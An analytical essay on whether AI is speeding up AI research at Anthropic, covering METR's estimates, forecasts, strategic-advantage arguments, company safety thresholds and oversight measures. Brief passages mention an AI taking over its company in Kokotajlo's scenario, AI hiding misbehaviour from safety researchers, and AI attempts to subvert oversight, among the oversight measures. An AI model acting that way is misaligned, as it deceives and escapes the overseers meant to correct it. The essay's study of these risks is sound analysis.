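The contest also can't be used to test METR's 80% directly. Its first 77 records came before most of the period in which METR thinks AI's help became large, and it involves a tiny model. It also lists only successful attempts, so nobody knows how many agents tried and failed, or how much compute they used. Companies run their best agents on their own code, and the record of that work isn't public.

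### Chips for experiments

The strongest rival explanation for the acceleration at Anthropic is an increase in compute for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Tadepalli notes that it did not rule out faster growth in the supply of chips for testing ideas. Tadepalli first wrote an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, then changed position about two weeks later.

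Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, calculates that AI's share of the acceleration would be below 50% if experiment compute were twice what the old trend implied. The calculation uses a Cobb-Douglas function from Ryan Greenblatt, with a weight of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on experiment compute. Even without help from AI, doubling experiment compute would make software improve 1.37 times as fast and overall progress about 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli thinks such growth in compute is extremely likely. A company whose researchers suddenly get much more done has a strong reason to give them more chips, since their new ideas would otherwise have to wait to be tested.

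Anthropic had a real incentive to buy more chips, but that doesn't show that it bought them. It might have wanted twice as many and been unable to get them, or it might have had to keep them for customers.

Even with perfect records, there would be no single correct share, because faster researchers and extra chips make each other more useful. Suppose both are 2.5 times what they would otherwise have been, and software normally supplies two-thirds of progress. With Greenblatt's equation, software then improves 2.5 times as fast and the overall pace doubles. The share depends on what one takes away:

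- **Take away AI's help and keep the extra chips.** The pace falls from 2 to 1.34. AI's help accounts for 66% of the acceleration.
- **Add AI's help to the original supply of chips.** The pace rises from 1 to 1.44. AI's help accounts for 44%.
- **Suppose Anthropic bought the chips only because AI had made its researchers faster.** Without AI it would have had neither, so AI accounts for all of it.

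A research speed-up holds compute fixed at what the company has, as the first calculation does. The speed-up of overall progress is then 2 ÷ 1.34, or about 1.5. Someone forecasting how quickly AI will improve next year may care more about the last calculation, because the company will presumably buy even more chips if AI helps more. Unless METR specifies what it holds fixed, its 80% could mean any of the three.

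### The forecasts of November 10

Five days after METR published its assessment, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project brought their forecasts forward sharply and calculated a speed-up of 1.7 in overall progress. In August, the probability of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November had been below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of their models, the most aggressive one. They put the new figure five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, although at the end of 2025 they had judged the research speed-up to be far behind it.

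Others had been just as cautious. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that making engineers 1.6 times as fast would make overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. All the forecasters now thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028.

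They checked the date in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the levels of automation that Anthropic reports | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a speed-up of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |

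The last method gives the earliest date, but the runs that match were very unlikely under the model, so the forecast depends on how the model behaves in cases its authors had little reason to get right. Adding a second condition, a speed-up of 1.2 in May, makes the dates later because the matching runs then grow more slowly between May and November. Lifland and colleagues describe their search for what had gone wrong in the model as highly preliminary, and it didn't reach strong conclusions.

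Several of the other methods avoid that problem, but they all take about a year of figures from Anthropic and extend them for another year. If the true speed-up in November was 1.3, which is what 80% of an acceleration of 1.4 gives, much of the surprise disappears. That speed-up would still be on the high side of what Greenblatt expected, but it would not justify moving a forecast by a year or more.

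### What the sceptics answered

Tadepalli doubts that AI could be speeding up Anthropic's researchers as much as the acceleration requires. In Greenblatt's model, AI has to make them about 7 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.6 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that a company in that position would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experiment compute, than give up its AI models, which few researchers would say is true of their company.

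OpenAI did ask its researchers a question of this kind. The median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's compute, or 40% of its staff, to keep using the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into an uplift of about 1.3 and a speed-up in overall progress of 1.10 to 1.12, and thinks the true figure is somewhat higher. It should be, because the researchers were valuing only the improvement over GPT-5.2, which was already a capable coding model, and the total also includes the benefit of GPT-5.2 itself. OpenAI may also be getting less out of its AI than Anthropic does.

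Tadepalli also cites Google DeepMind's recovery. In spring 2026 its best public model was far behind those of OpenAI and Anthropic, but by November it had largely caught up. If better internal AI mainly determined the pace of research, the companies with the best AI should have pulled further ahead. This is suggestive, but a follower can copy ideas that the leaders had to discover, and the gap between the companies' unreleased models may not have narrowed.

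Naam disputes the link between the index and useful work. From June to October, the length of real internal tasks that OpenAI's models could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts had implied. METR had limited its claim to well-specified tasks, so the two findings are compatible. But most of the research that AI would have to take over is not well specified, and forecasts that extend the index into 2027 assume that progress on the index will carry over to that research.

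Some people who accept METR's numbers still think the new forecasts go too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. Mowshowitz was more puzzled by how surprised everyone was, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been reporting much the same thing for months.

Davidson is less confident than the AI Futures Project about what happens after full automation. Davidson (2026), *Updates from METR report*, treats the assessment as strong evidence that AI will take over research soon, and moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate further. The doubled pace is evidence against only the tightest compute bottlenecks. It doesn't show whether a shortage of compute would cap the speed-up at several times today's pace, because nobody has come near that pace.

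Davidson also argues that if AI did not cause the acceleration, and progress doubled without much more research labour, each unit of research must have produced more progress than people had thought. Those higher returns would make a software intelligence explosion more likely once AI did take over research. The argument does not hold if some other input, such as hiring or compute for experiments, also grew faster. The published evidence leaves that possibility open for Anthropic.

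## Whether a known speed-up tells us what happens to the economy and the balance of power

In August 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey with separate questions about how fast AI would improve and what faster progress would do to the world. Eight participants were experts in forecasting AI. The other ten were "superforecasters", people without special expertise in AI who had done unusually well in forecasting tournaments.

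METR defined a threefold acceleration as effective compute growing in two years by at least the factor it had grown in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. If it grew tenfold a year in those six years, it would have to grow a millionfold in two years. Participants gave the probability that such an acceleration would happen in some two-year period before 2029. The definition counts extra chips as well as better software, so it describes an acceleration, not a research speed-up. Both groups doubted that the growth in chips would speed up much, and thought an acceleration would most likely come from better ways to improve a model after its main training.

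| Question | Experts (median) | Superforecasters (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold acceleration before 2029 | 20% | 8% |
| The same, if AI does better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month | 20.5% | 18% |
| Each of four extreme social outcomes | above 18% | below 0.5% |

The two groups nearly agreed about speed once they assumed that AI could do a month's research, almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. Other evidence would have done less to resolve the disagreement. Many participants already expected AI to beat people at day-long research tasks by 2027, so seeing it happen would have told them little. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert group thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

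The extreme outcomes included global energy consumption doubling or halving within a year, and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For these outcomes, the experts' and superforecasters' median estimates differed by a factor of more than 36. Assuming a threefold or even a tenfold acceleration did not close the gap, because both groups raised their estimates by similar factors. If both had doubled, for example, the experts would have gone from 18% to 36% and the superforecasters from 0.5% to 1%, leaving the ratio between them the same.

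People can agree about the speed of AI progress and still disagree enormously about its consequences. This is good evidence that the two questions are worth asking separately, but the survey didn't separate them completely. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI could do nearly everything people can, and they expected such AI to change energy use massively. The superforecasters were split on whether it meant that, and they also expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit the effects. Some of the disagreement was therefore about what the AI would be able to do. The question about speed also involved economics, because participants had to compare old and new models by imagining how much economic value a panel of experts would say each one had.

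The numbers themselves are uncertain. With eight experts, the median is the midpoint of two people's answers, and on several questions the participants differed by several orders of magnitude. Similar forecasters have also underestimated AI progress before. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert in late 2025 predicted that the best score on a hard programming benchmark would reach 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems. That record is a reason to doubt the 20% and the 8%, but it is little evidence about who was right on the consequences.

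Energy consumption is also a poor measure of power, which can shift before the economy changes at all.

### What economists expect if AI progress is rapid

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, gave participants three scenarios for 2030 that described the AI's abilities instead of only its rate of improvement. In the "rapid" scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and can do years of research in months or even days. An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Participants could assume that regulation or slow adoption would keep the AI out of use.

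The 69 economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study. Assuming it happened, their median forecast for annual US growth in 2050 was 3.5%, with an 80% interval of 1% to 7%. Their overall forecast was 2.5%. The extra percentage point would make the economy about 25% larger by 2050, which is far short of an economic explosion.

Karger and colleagues then measured how much of the disagreement about the economy came from disagreement about AI. Only 5.2% of the variance was between scenarios, according to a summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026). So roughly 95% of the variance would remain if everyone learned which scenario would come true. That figure is an average over all three scenarios, and the economists were much less certain about growth in the rapid one.

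A model from the Anthropic Institute (Jones, Sacher and colleagues, 2026) produces a very different result. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the economy grows by 15% a year. Jones and colleagues assume that AI is doing the work, while Karger and colleagues specified only that it could, so slow adoption may explain much of the difference. Neither figure can be derived from a research speed-up alone.

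### Bostrom on speed and strategic advantage

The balance of power depends on who is ahead as well as on how fast everyone is progressing. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) covers the speed of takeoff in one chapter and whether the leading project would gain a decisive strategic advantage in the next.

Bostrom connects takeoff speed to the balance of power by comparing the length of the takeoff with the gap between projects. Suppose the nearest rival is three months behind. If the takeoff lasts a week, the leader will finish before the rival starts. If it lasts ten years, they will go through almost all of it together. If it lasts several months, the leader may or may not finish before the rival starts. We therefore can't tell from the speed alone whether one project will dominate, because that also depends on how far behind its rivals are.

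He also thought that the leader might win "even if the takeoff is not fast", because progress would accelerate after what he called the crossover, when the AI system starts to contribute most of its own improvement. The leader would reach that point first and could pull away. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, pointed out that before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, so the rest of the world is probably improving about as fast.

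Another reader in the same discussion argued that a project does not need to outproduce the world if it can control the right small part of it, such as the armed forces. Paul Christiano replied that even an enormous gain in productivity might not be enough. A project with a budget of $1 billion that became 10,000 times as productive would be worth about $10 trillion a year, still a modest fraction of world output. A 1,000-fold gain would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. Christiano accepted that a very fast change in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took others by surprise. Without such a change, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies.

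### What a three-month lead is worth

Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B, and A builds AI that makes its research ten times as fast. B builds equally good AI three months later. In those three months, A does research that would have taken 30 months at the old rate. After that, the two companies move at the same speed, so B remains three months behind on the calendar, but that gap now represents 30 months of progress at the old rate.

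The result depends on when B speeds up, and on whether it does at all.

| What happens | Gap in progress, at the old rate | Time B needs to reach A's present level |
|---|---|---|
| Neither company speeds up | 3 months | 3 months |
| Each speeds up tenfold when it reaches the same level | 30 months | 3 months |
| Both speed up tenfold at the same moment | 3 months | 9 days |
| Only A speeds up (figures after one year) | 111 months | 111 months |

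The case in the third row could happen if A sold its best AI to everyone, including B. The case in the fourth could happen if B had no chips to run automated researchers on, perhaps because of export controls. All the speed-ups in the table are tenfold, but the lead ranges from nine days to more than nine years.

Daniel Kokotajlo once overlooked this effect. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), he argued from history that a 30-year technological lead had probably been enough for dominance since the industrial revolution. If AI made progress 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough, and leads of that size are fairly common.

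In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew a key step in his argument. He had assumed that a leader could keep its lead for several years, but a lead measured in time shrinks when everyone speeds up. A company with 30 secret ideas is three years ahead if its rivals find ten ideas a year, and about four months ahead if they find a hundred. The company can keep a constant lead in time only if its progress comes from its own secrets. If 90% of its new ideas come from public research, its rivals speed up almost as much as it does.

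Kokotajlo still thought dominance was possible if research was concentrated enough. He thought it would probably be enough for one company to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Leaks and spying may also speed up less than research does, which would help a company keep its ideas secret. Forecasting the balance of power therefore requires knowing how much of the speed-up stays inside one company.

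A's lead can also end if its algorithms reach a point where they can hardly improve, because B will reach the same point three months later. B would also catch up if A paused for three months to check that its AI is safe.

### Turning better AI into power

Thirty months of progress in AI software isn't thirty months of progress in weapons or manufacturing. Before anyone can tell whether A's lead, or its country's, will bring dominance, they need to know at least the following:

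- Whether armies and firms can put the AI to use. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, that military impact depends mostly on assimilation. He compared armed forces that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast who can't open their mouth.
- Whether they can build what it designs. A cyberattack needs little more than computers, but a missile shield needs thousands of interceptors and factories to make them.
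- Whether A can stop others from stealing its models. If B steals A's automated researcher, B gets the same speed-up at once and skips the research that produced it.
- What rivals do when they learn of the lead. They might copy A, negotiate, hide their weapons better or attack its data centres.

Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI give an example in which faster research clearly would affect the balance of power. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes progress in detecting submarines ten times as fast. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress at the old rate, before the United States had deployed the last of its twelve planned *Columbia*-class submarines, which are supposed to deter nuclear attack because enemies can't find them. But this example assumes a tenfold speed-up in undersea sensing, where researchers have to build instruments and test them at sea. A tenfold speed-up in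 AI software might produce a much smaller one there.

How rivals respond may depend on the speed they expect. Pruet and colleagues compare two extreme cases. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, a country that is behind loses more by attacking the leader than by waiting. If a small lead could suddenly become decisive, the country that is behind has a stronger reason to attack first. A forecast of very fast research could therefore make a lead more dangerous to hold. But the attack might come too late if the leader does its research in secret. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, calls automated AI research a potential source of major strategic surprise.

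### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that speed would settle most questions about the economy and the balance of power. He starts with AI research in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, an essay in his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, where he says a leading company could run the equivalent of about 100 million human researchers. He accepts that limited compute would keep them from speeding up research a millionfold, but thinks they could speed it up at least tenfold, which would fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year and produce superintelligence.

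Superintelligent AI would then do research in other fields. It would solve robotics, which Aschenbrenner considers mainly a problem of algorithms, and robots would build factories that made more robots. Economic growth might reach 30% a year or more. He concedes that regulation could slow parts of the economy and that robots might cause a few years' delay. But he expects competition to push governments to remove such barriers for military production.

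In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in numbers. But the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead, and the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

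The arithmetic is roughly right for the longer leads. If military technology advanced ten times as fast, a lead of two to three years would equal 20 to 30 years of progress at the old rate, but a three-month lead would equal only two and a half years. For three months to equal 25 years, progress would have to be 100 times as fast. Aschenbrenner says that "mere months" might be enough after a rapid intelligence explosion, but there he relies on a difference in kind, such as superhuman hacking that shuts down an enemy's forces.

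The Gulf War was also fought between armies that already had their weapons. The coalition had spent decades building its equipment and training people to use it. A country that had designs 25 years ahead of its rival's but no time to build them would be in a much weaker position than the coalition was. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence too. Better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Pimpale (2026) also argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a large lead in AI could make deterrence less reliable.

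Two security researchers are more doubtful in the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*. They accept that a very fast takeoff would give rivals less time to adapt, which could leave them dangerously exposed for a while. But they say armed forces would still have to test new systems and change their doctrine, and a leader would have to risk the country on those systems working the first time. Even a 95% effective first strike would be a gamble, they say, because a country with 400 usable warheads would still have 20 left.

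They also point out that the United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to conquer the world. A country that can dominate others may choose not to for moral or political reasons, and no one could predict that choice by measuring research speed.

Aschenbrenner gives good reasons to think that a long lead in superintelligence would be extremely valuable, but weaker reasons to think that a short one would bring dominance over a nuclear power. His argument also doesn't establish who would have the lead. He expects Western companies to be ahead in algorithms, but thinks that China could steal those algorithms and build power stations faster. In the decade before he wrote, China had added electricity capacity about equal to the United States' total.

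### Three feedback loops and who controls them

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why the source of fast progress affects who gains power. AI can improve AI software, design better chips, and, together with robots, build more chip factories. Each gives AI developers more effective compute, which produces better AI.

Forethought expects the loops to start in that order. It expects software to come first for much the same reasons Kokotajlo and Lifland gave for expecting AI companies to automate their own research early. Chip design depends more on specialised knowledge that experts pass on to apprentices, and chip production needs advanced robots. Each loop adds to the ones already running, so there are three likely kinds of intelligence explosion.

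| What AI improves | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Who would control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | Training a new model, about 3 months | about 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, mostly in the US |
| Software and chip technology | Adapting factories and making the new chips, many months | about 75% | The same owners, with indirect power for chip suppliers in places such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands |
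| Software, chip technology and chip production | Building new factories, years | about 90% | Many owners across industry, perhaps including China and the Gulf states |

The probabilities are very rough and don't account for regulation or war. They increase toward the bottom of the table because each kind of explosion includes the loops in the rows above it.

AI capabilities could start improving three times as fast as they do now because automated researchers find better algorithms for existing chips, or because robots build chip factories very quickly. A graph of AI capabilities could look the same in both cases. If the speed-up came from better algorithms, a single American company might pull far ahead. If it came from building factories, the company would need miners, builders and power suppliers in many countries, and any of them could bargain for a share of the benefits or refuse to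 cooperate.

The research speed-up is measured with compute held fixed, so it gives some evidence about the balance of power, though it can't identify the winner. A very large speed-up would mean that software alone can drive fast progress, which makes concentrated power more likely. If the speed-up is small, more of the progress would depend on chips and factories, and the people who make them would hold more of the power.

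A known speed-up may help us predict only the first stage of what follows. In a scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, a software explosion improves efficiency about a thousandfold and then slows down, and chips and factories drive a second explosion later. Rivals of the company that led the first stage might reach the same limits a few months after it did, and the second stage might favour countries that can build quickly.

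Aschenbrenner describes the same stages, from software to robots to factories, but assumes that the early leader can probably keep its position. That could be right if the leader can disable its rivals with software alone. If it needs millions of drones first, the countries with the most factories have a chance to catch up. The two analyses differ more on whether a lead in software can be turned into power before industry becomes the bottleneck than on how fast research could go.

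Forethought's table lists the owners of chips and factories, but owners can lose control of what they own. A government could take over a company's data centres once it realised what they could do. Kokotajlo has imagined the reverse, in which a company uses AI-assisted lobbying to gain control of its government without a war. In his scenario, the company's own AI has probably already taken over the company.

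## Limits on AI research speed in company safety policies

Some AI companies' safety policies set a threshold for the pace of AI progress. If AI pushes the pace past that threshold, the company is supposed to take stronger precautions. These policies need a specific threshold even though estimates of the pace are very uncertain.

### Anthropic's rule

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, gives two ways to cross the threshold for automated research. Anthropic crosses it if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. It also crosses it if AI progress speeds up dramatically, which requires all of the following:

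- AI capabilities improve twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, or Anthropic expects that they will.
- That pace is also twice the fastest that Anthropic sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff or compute.
- Progress seems likely to accelerate even more if the trend continues.

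"Twice as fast" means two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the pace, it grows 81-fold. If compute still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal progress.

Doubling researchers' productivity would fall far short of doubling the overall pace of progress. With equal weights on labour and experiment compute, it would make algorithms improve about 1.4 times as fast and raise the overall pace by about 20%. The February wording of Anthropic's policy, about compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, could have meant either kind of doubling. Anthropic clarified it in April after readers pointed out the ambiguity.

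The choice of baseline also affects how fast progress must be to count as doubled. Suppose progress ran at a pace of 1 until April 2024 and at 1.9 since then, roughly as Epoch AI's index suggests. The average for 2018–2024 is about 1.1, so doubling it requires a pace of 2.2, while doubling the fastest sustained pace requires 3.8. If the baseline is the 2018–2024 average, the training methods that people invented in 2024 would have brought the pace most of the way to a doubling before AI helped much.

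In July Anthropic decided that AI's help, however large, doesn't meet the threshold if it only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, for example because ideas have become harder to find. Its reason was that the pace of research may well stay constant in that case. An estimate of AI's help is therefore not enough to tell whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it admits has been difficult to define.

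Anthropic's policy requires the old pace to have lasted three model generations but sets no minimum duration for the new one. Anthropic relies instead on a judgement about whether the acceleration will continue.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI set a much higher threshold in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. AI reaches the "critical" level for self-improvement if it is a superhuman AI research scientist, or if it produces new generations of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 (four weeks, for example) and keeps up that pace for several months. If algorithms normally supply half of progress and training compute grows as before, algorithms must improve nine times as fast to make overall progress five times as fast. With equal weights on labour and experiment compute, that requires a labour uplift of 81, compared with 9 for Anthropic's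 doubling.

A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold, "high", if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. That could happen long before overall progress doubled.

OpenAI may have changed these definitions since. It was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its model Astra came close to a critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI is also trying to build an automated AI researcher, the kind of system described in its critical threshold for AI self-improvement. *Building standards for the next phase of AI* lists this as part of the first of the company's three main goals.

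The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a threshold for AI that has helped make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. Another threshold is for AI that could do all the work of any Google team trying to improve AI, at a similar cost. Like Anthropic, the company separates faster progress from the ability to replace researchers, so its AI could reach one threshold well before the other.

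### What Anthropic has to do

Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its earlier policy was to stop training models past a certain level unless it could be certain they were safe. It dropped that pledge in February 2026, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports. One executive argued that promises by a single company made little sense if its competitors were racing ahead.

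Anthropic now plans to respond with ambitious security research, systematic tests of Claude's behaviour, and risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It also wants to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes these plans as a commitment to pursue the goals in the company's safety roadmap, but Anthropic calls them public goals rather than hard commitments.

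The policy also recommends that every leading company at this point be able to make a strong argument that even a powerful state couldn't cause a catastrophe by stealing its models, and that even its own chief executive couldn't cause one by misusing them. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet this standard if other companies don't.

It does promise to delay development in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a model past the threshold, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon build one can make that case, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good. Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and has weak precautions.

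### The threshold in 2026

Anthropic concluded in its February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report didn't adequately support this conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and too few answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument didn't account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

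METR still agreed with the conclusion. Its own tests since the model's release suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research in any important field, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. Other evidence can make up for a poor survey when a model is far from a threshold, but this is much harder when the model is close.

By August, Anthropic was close to a twofold speedup in research from AI. Its public *Risk Report* (2026), which covered its models as of July 15, said the speedup had not yet reached a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly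 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate but didn't say how close that estimate was to the threshold of 2, which readers needed to know. If an estimate of 1.97 is about as imprecise as METR's later measurement, which had a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, the chance that the true figure is above 2 is about 46%. An estimate of 2.03 would have reversed the public verdict but raised that chance only to 54%. With the same imprecision, Anthropic would need an estimate of about 2.5 to be 90% sure that it had crossed the threshold, and about 1.6 to be 90% sure that it hadn't.

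If acting too late is worse than acting too early, a company should act before its best estimate reaches 2. For example, if acting too late would do three times as much damage, it makes sense to act once the chance that the true value is above 2 exceeds 25%. With the same imprecision, that happens at an estimate of 1.8.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it hadn't. These positions are compatible, because someone who puts the chance of a crossing at 40% can call it plausible and still think it more likely that there wasn't one.

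They also had to judge what caused a speed-up. Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but thought AI had become a key factor in keeping progress fast. A company could therefore cross the threshold without its pace changing, if AI gradually replaced whatever had first made progress fast.

METR published its larger assessment of Anthropic on the same day, which found that progress had roughly doubled. A day later, Cotra, who works at METR but not on that project, concluded that Anthropic already seemed to have crossed the threshold.

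### The decision of November 10

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so US law required it to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compares the filings and shows that Anthropic changed this description twice in about two weeks. On October 26, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it stated that it had met the threshold.

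Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, didn't seem to meet the threshold, though Anthropic was uncertain. Both statements can be true because the threshold can apply to a whole company's pace, even if no single model is responsible for it.

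But some of Anthropic's duties depend on individual models. It must arrange a full outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold only because of models it hasn't built yet, it isn't clear when that duty begins. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

Counting expected progress makes sense because a capability index can rise only after researchers have finished a better model. By the time the trend is visible, the research behind it is months old. Precautions such as better security also take time to build, so if a company waited for proof, its protections would lag behind the current risks.

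But outsiders can't check the decision. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. It also stopped METR from publishing evidence that included Anthropic's forecasts for future models. Slower progress than Anthropic expected won't necessarily show that the forecast was wrong, because the company might have slowed down on purpose, as it did later in November when it postponed its next large training run.

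### Measuring whether people can keep up

The speed of a company's AI research doesn't show whether anyone still understands what its AI is doing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan and colleagues) proposes 14 measures, some of which address this directly. The paper defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

Suppose a team spends 20 hours a week reviewing 100 code changes, or 12 minutes per change. If AI raises the number of changes to 800 and the team doubles its reviewing time to 40 hours, each change gets 3 minutes. The team is doing more oversight, but the gap between the oversight it does and the oversight it needs has probably grown. It might not have if the AI makes fewer mistakes than people did, or if another AI does some of the checking well.

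The table sorts most of the proposed measures by what they can reveal.

| Measure | Evidence about speed | Evidence about consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on research tasks | What AI could speed up | Whether AI is better at safety research or at research that makes models more capable |
| Trials comparing people with AI | How much faster AI does particular tasks | The same comparison, at greater expense |
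| Staff surveys | How much faster people think they work | Whether safety teams gain as much as other teams |
| Capital's share of research spending, number of researchers, uses of compute | Indirect signs of how much work AI has taken over | Whether fewer people are left to check the work |
| Researchers' use of time | Which tasks AI has taken over | How much time people spend on review |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions, lists of what AI may do | Little | How much control people have handed over |
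| Later checks on whether oversight worked, attempts by AI to subvert it | Little | How often mistakes or sabotage get past people |

If a company spends $6 billion on chips and $4 billion on researchers, capital's share of its research spending is 60%. If AI agents then replace some researchers, and the company spends $12 billion on chips and $3 billion on people, the share rises to 80%. But the share would also rise if the company kept all its researchers and bought more chips to run bigger experiments. Capital's share is therefore an unreliable sign of automation, and it doesn't measure the speed of research.

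Some of the measures are most informative in pairs. If AI is making more of the important decisions while reviewers are finding more defects in its work, that is more worrying than either trend alone. A company could respond by handing decisions to AI more slowly, even if its overall pace of research hadn't changed.

The comparison between safety research and other research may matter even more. If AI doubles the pace of both, safety researchers have half as much time before each new level of capability but get twice as much done per month. If it doubles only the pace of capabilities research, they have half the time and get no more done per month. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up because its results are harder to measure. For example, safety research can appear to have succeeded when the AI is only hiding its misbehaviour.

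These consequences all occur inside an AI company. None of the measures would show how AI affects economic growth, and they are only indirectly relevant to the balance of power. For example, if a few people with AI can do the work of a large research staff, fewer employees can object to a dangerous decision.

### The case for a speed threshold

A speed threshold can give a company early warning of danger without requiring it to work out which danger will come first. Anthropic concentrates on AI research because it thinks faster AI progress could make weapons, robotics and other dangerous abilities arrive very quickly, and that AI research is easier to assess than those fields.

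A company can also apply such a limit without settling what AI will do to society. The two groups in METR's 2025 survey disagreed about the consequences, but people who disagree as much as they did could still agree on whether a company's rate of progress has doubled.

People who agree that AI research is speeding up might still disagree about how to respond. Someone who thinks the chance of disaster is tiny has little reason to accept a disruptive pause just because research is faster. A speed threshold avoids the argument about consequences only if the requirements it triggers are light enough for both sides to accept, such as more measurement, better security and outside review. Anthropic's threshold mostly triggers requirements like these, which makes it easier to defend as a warning but less effective as a limit on research speed.

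### The case against

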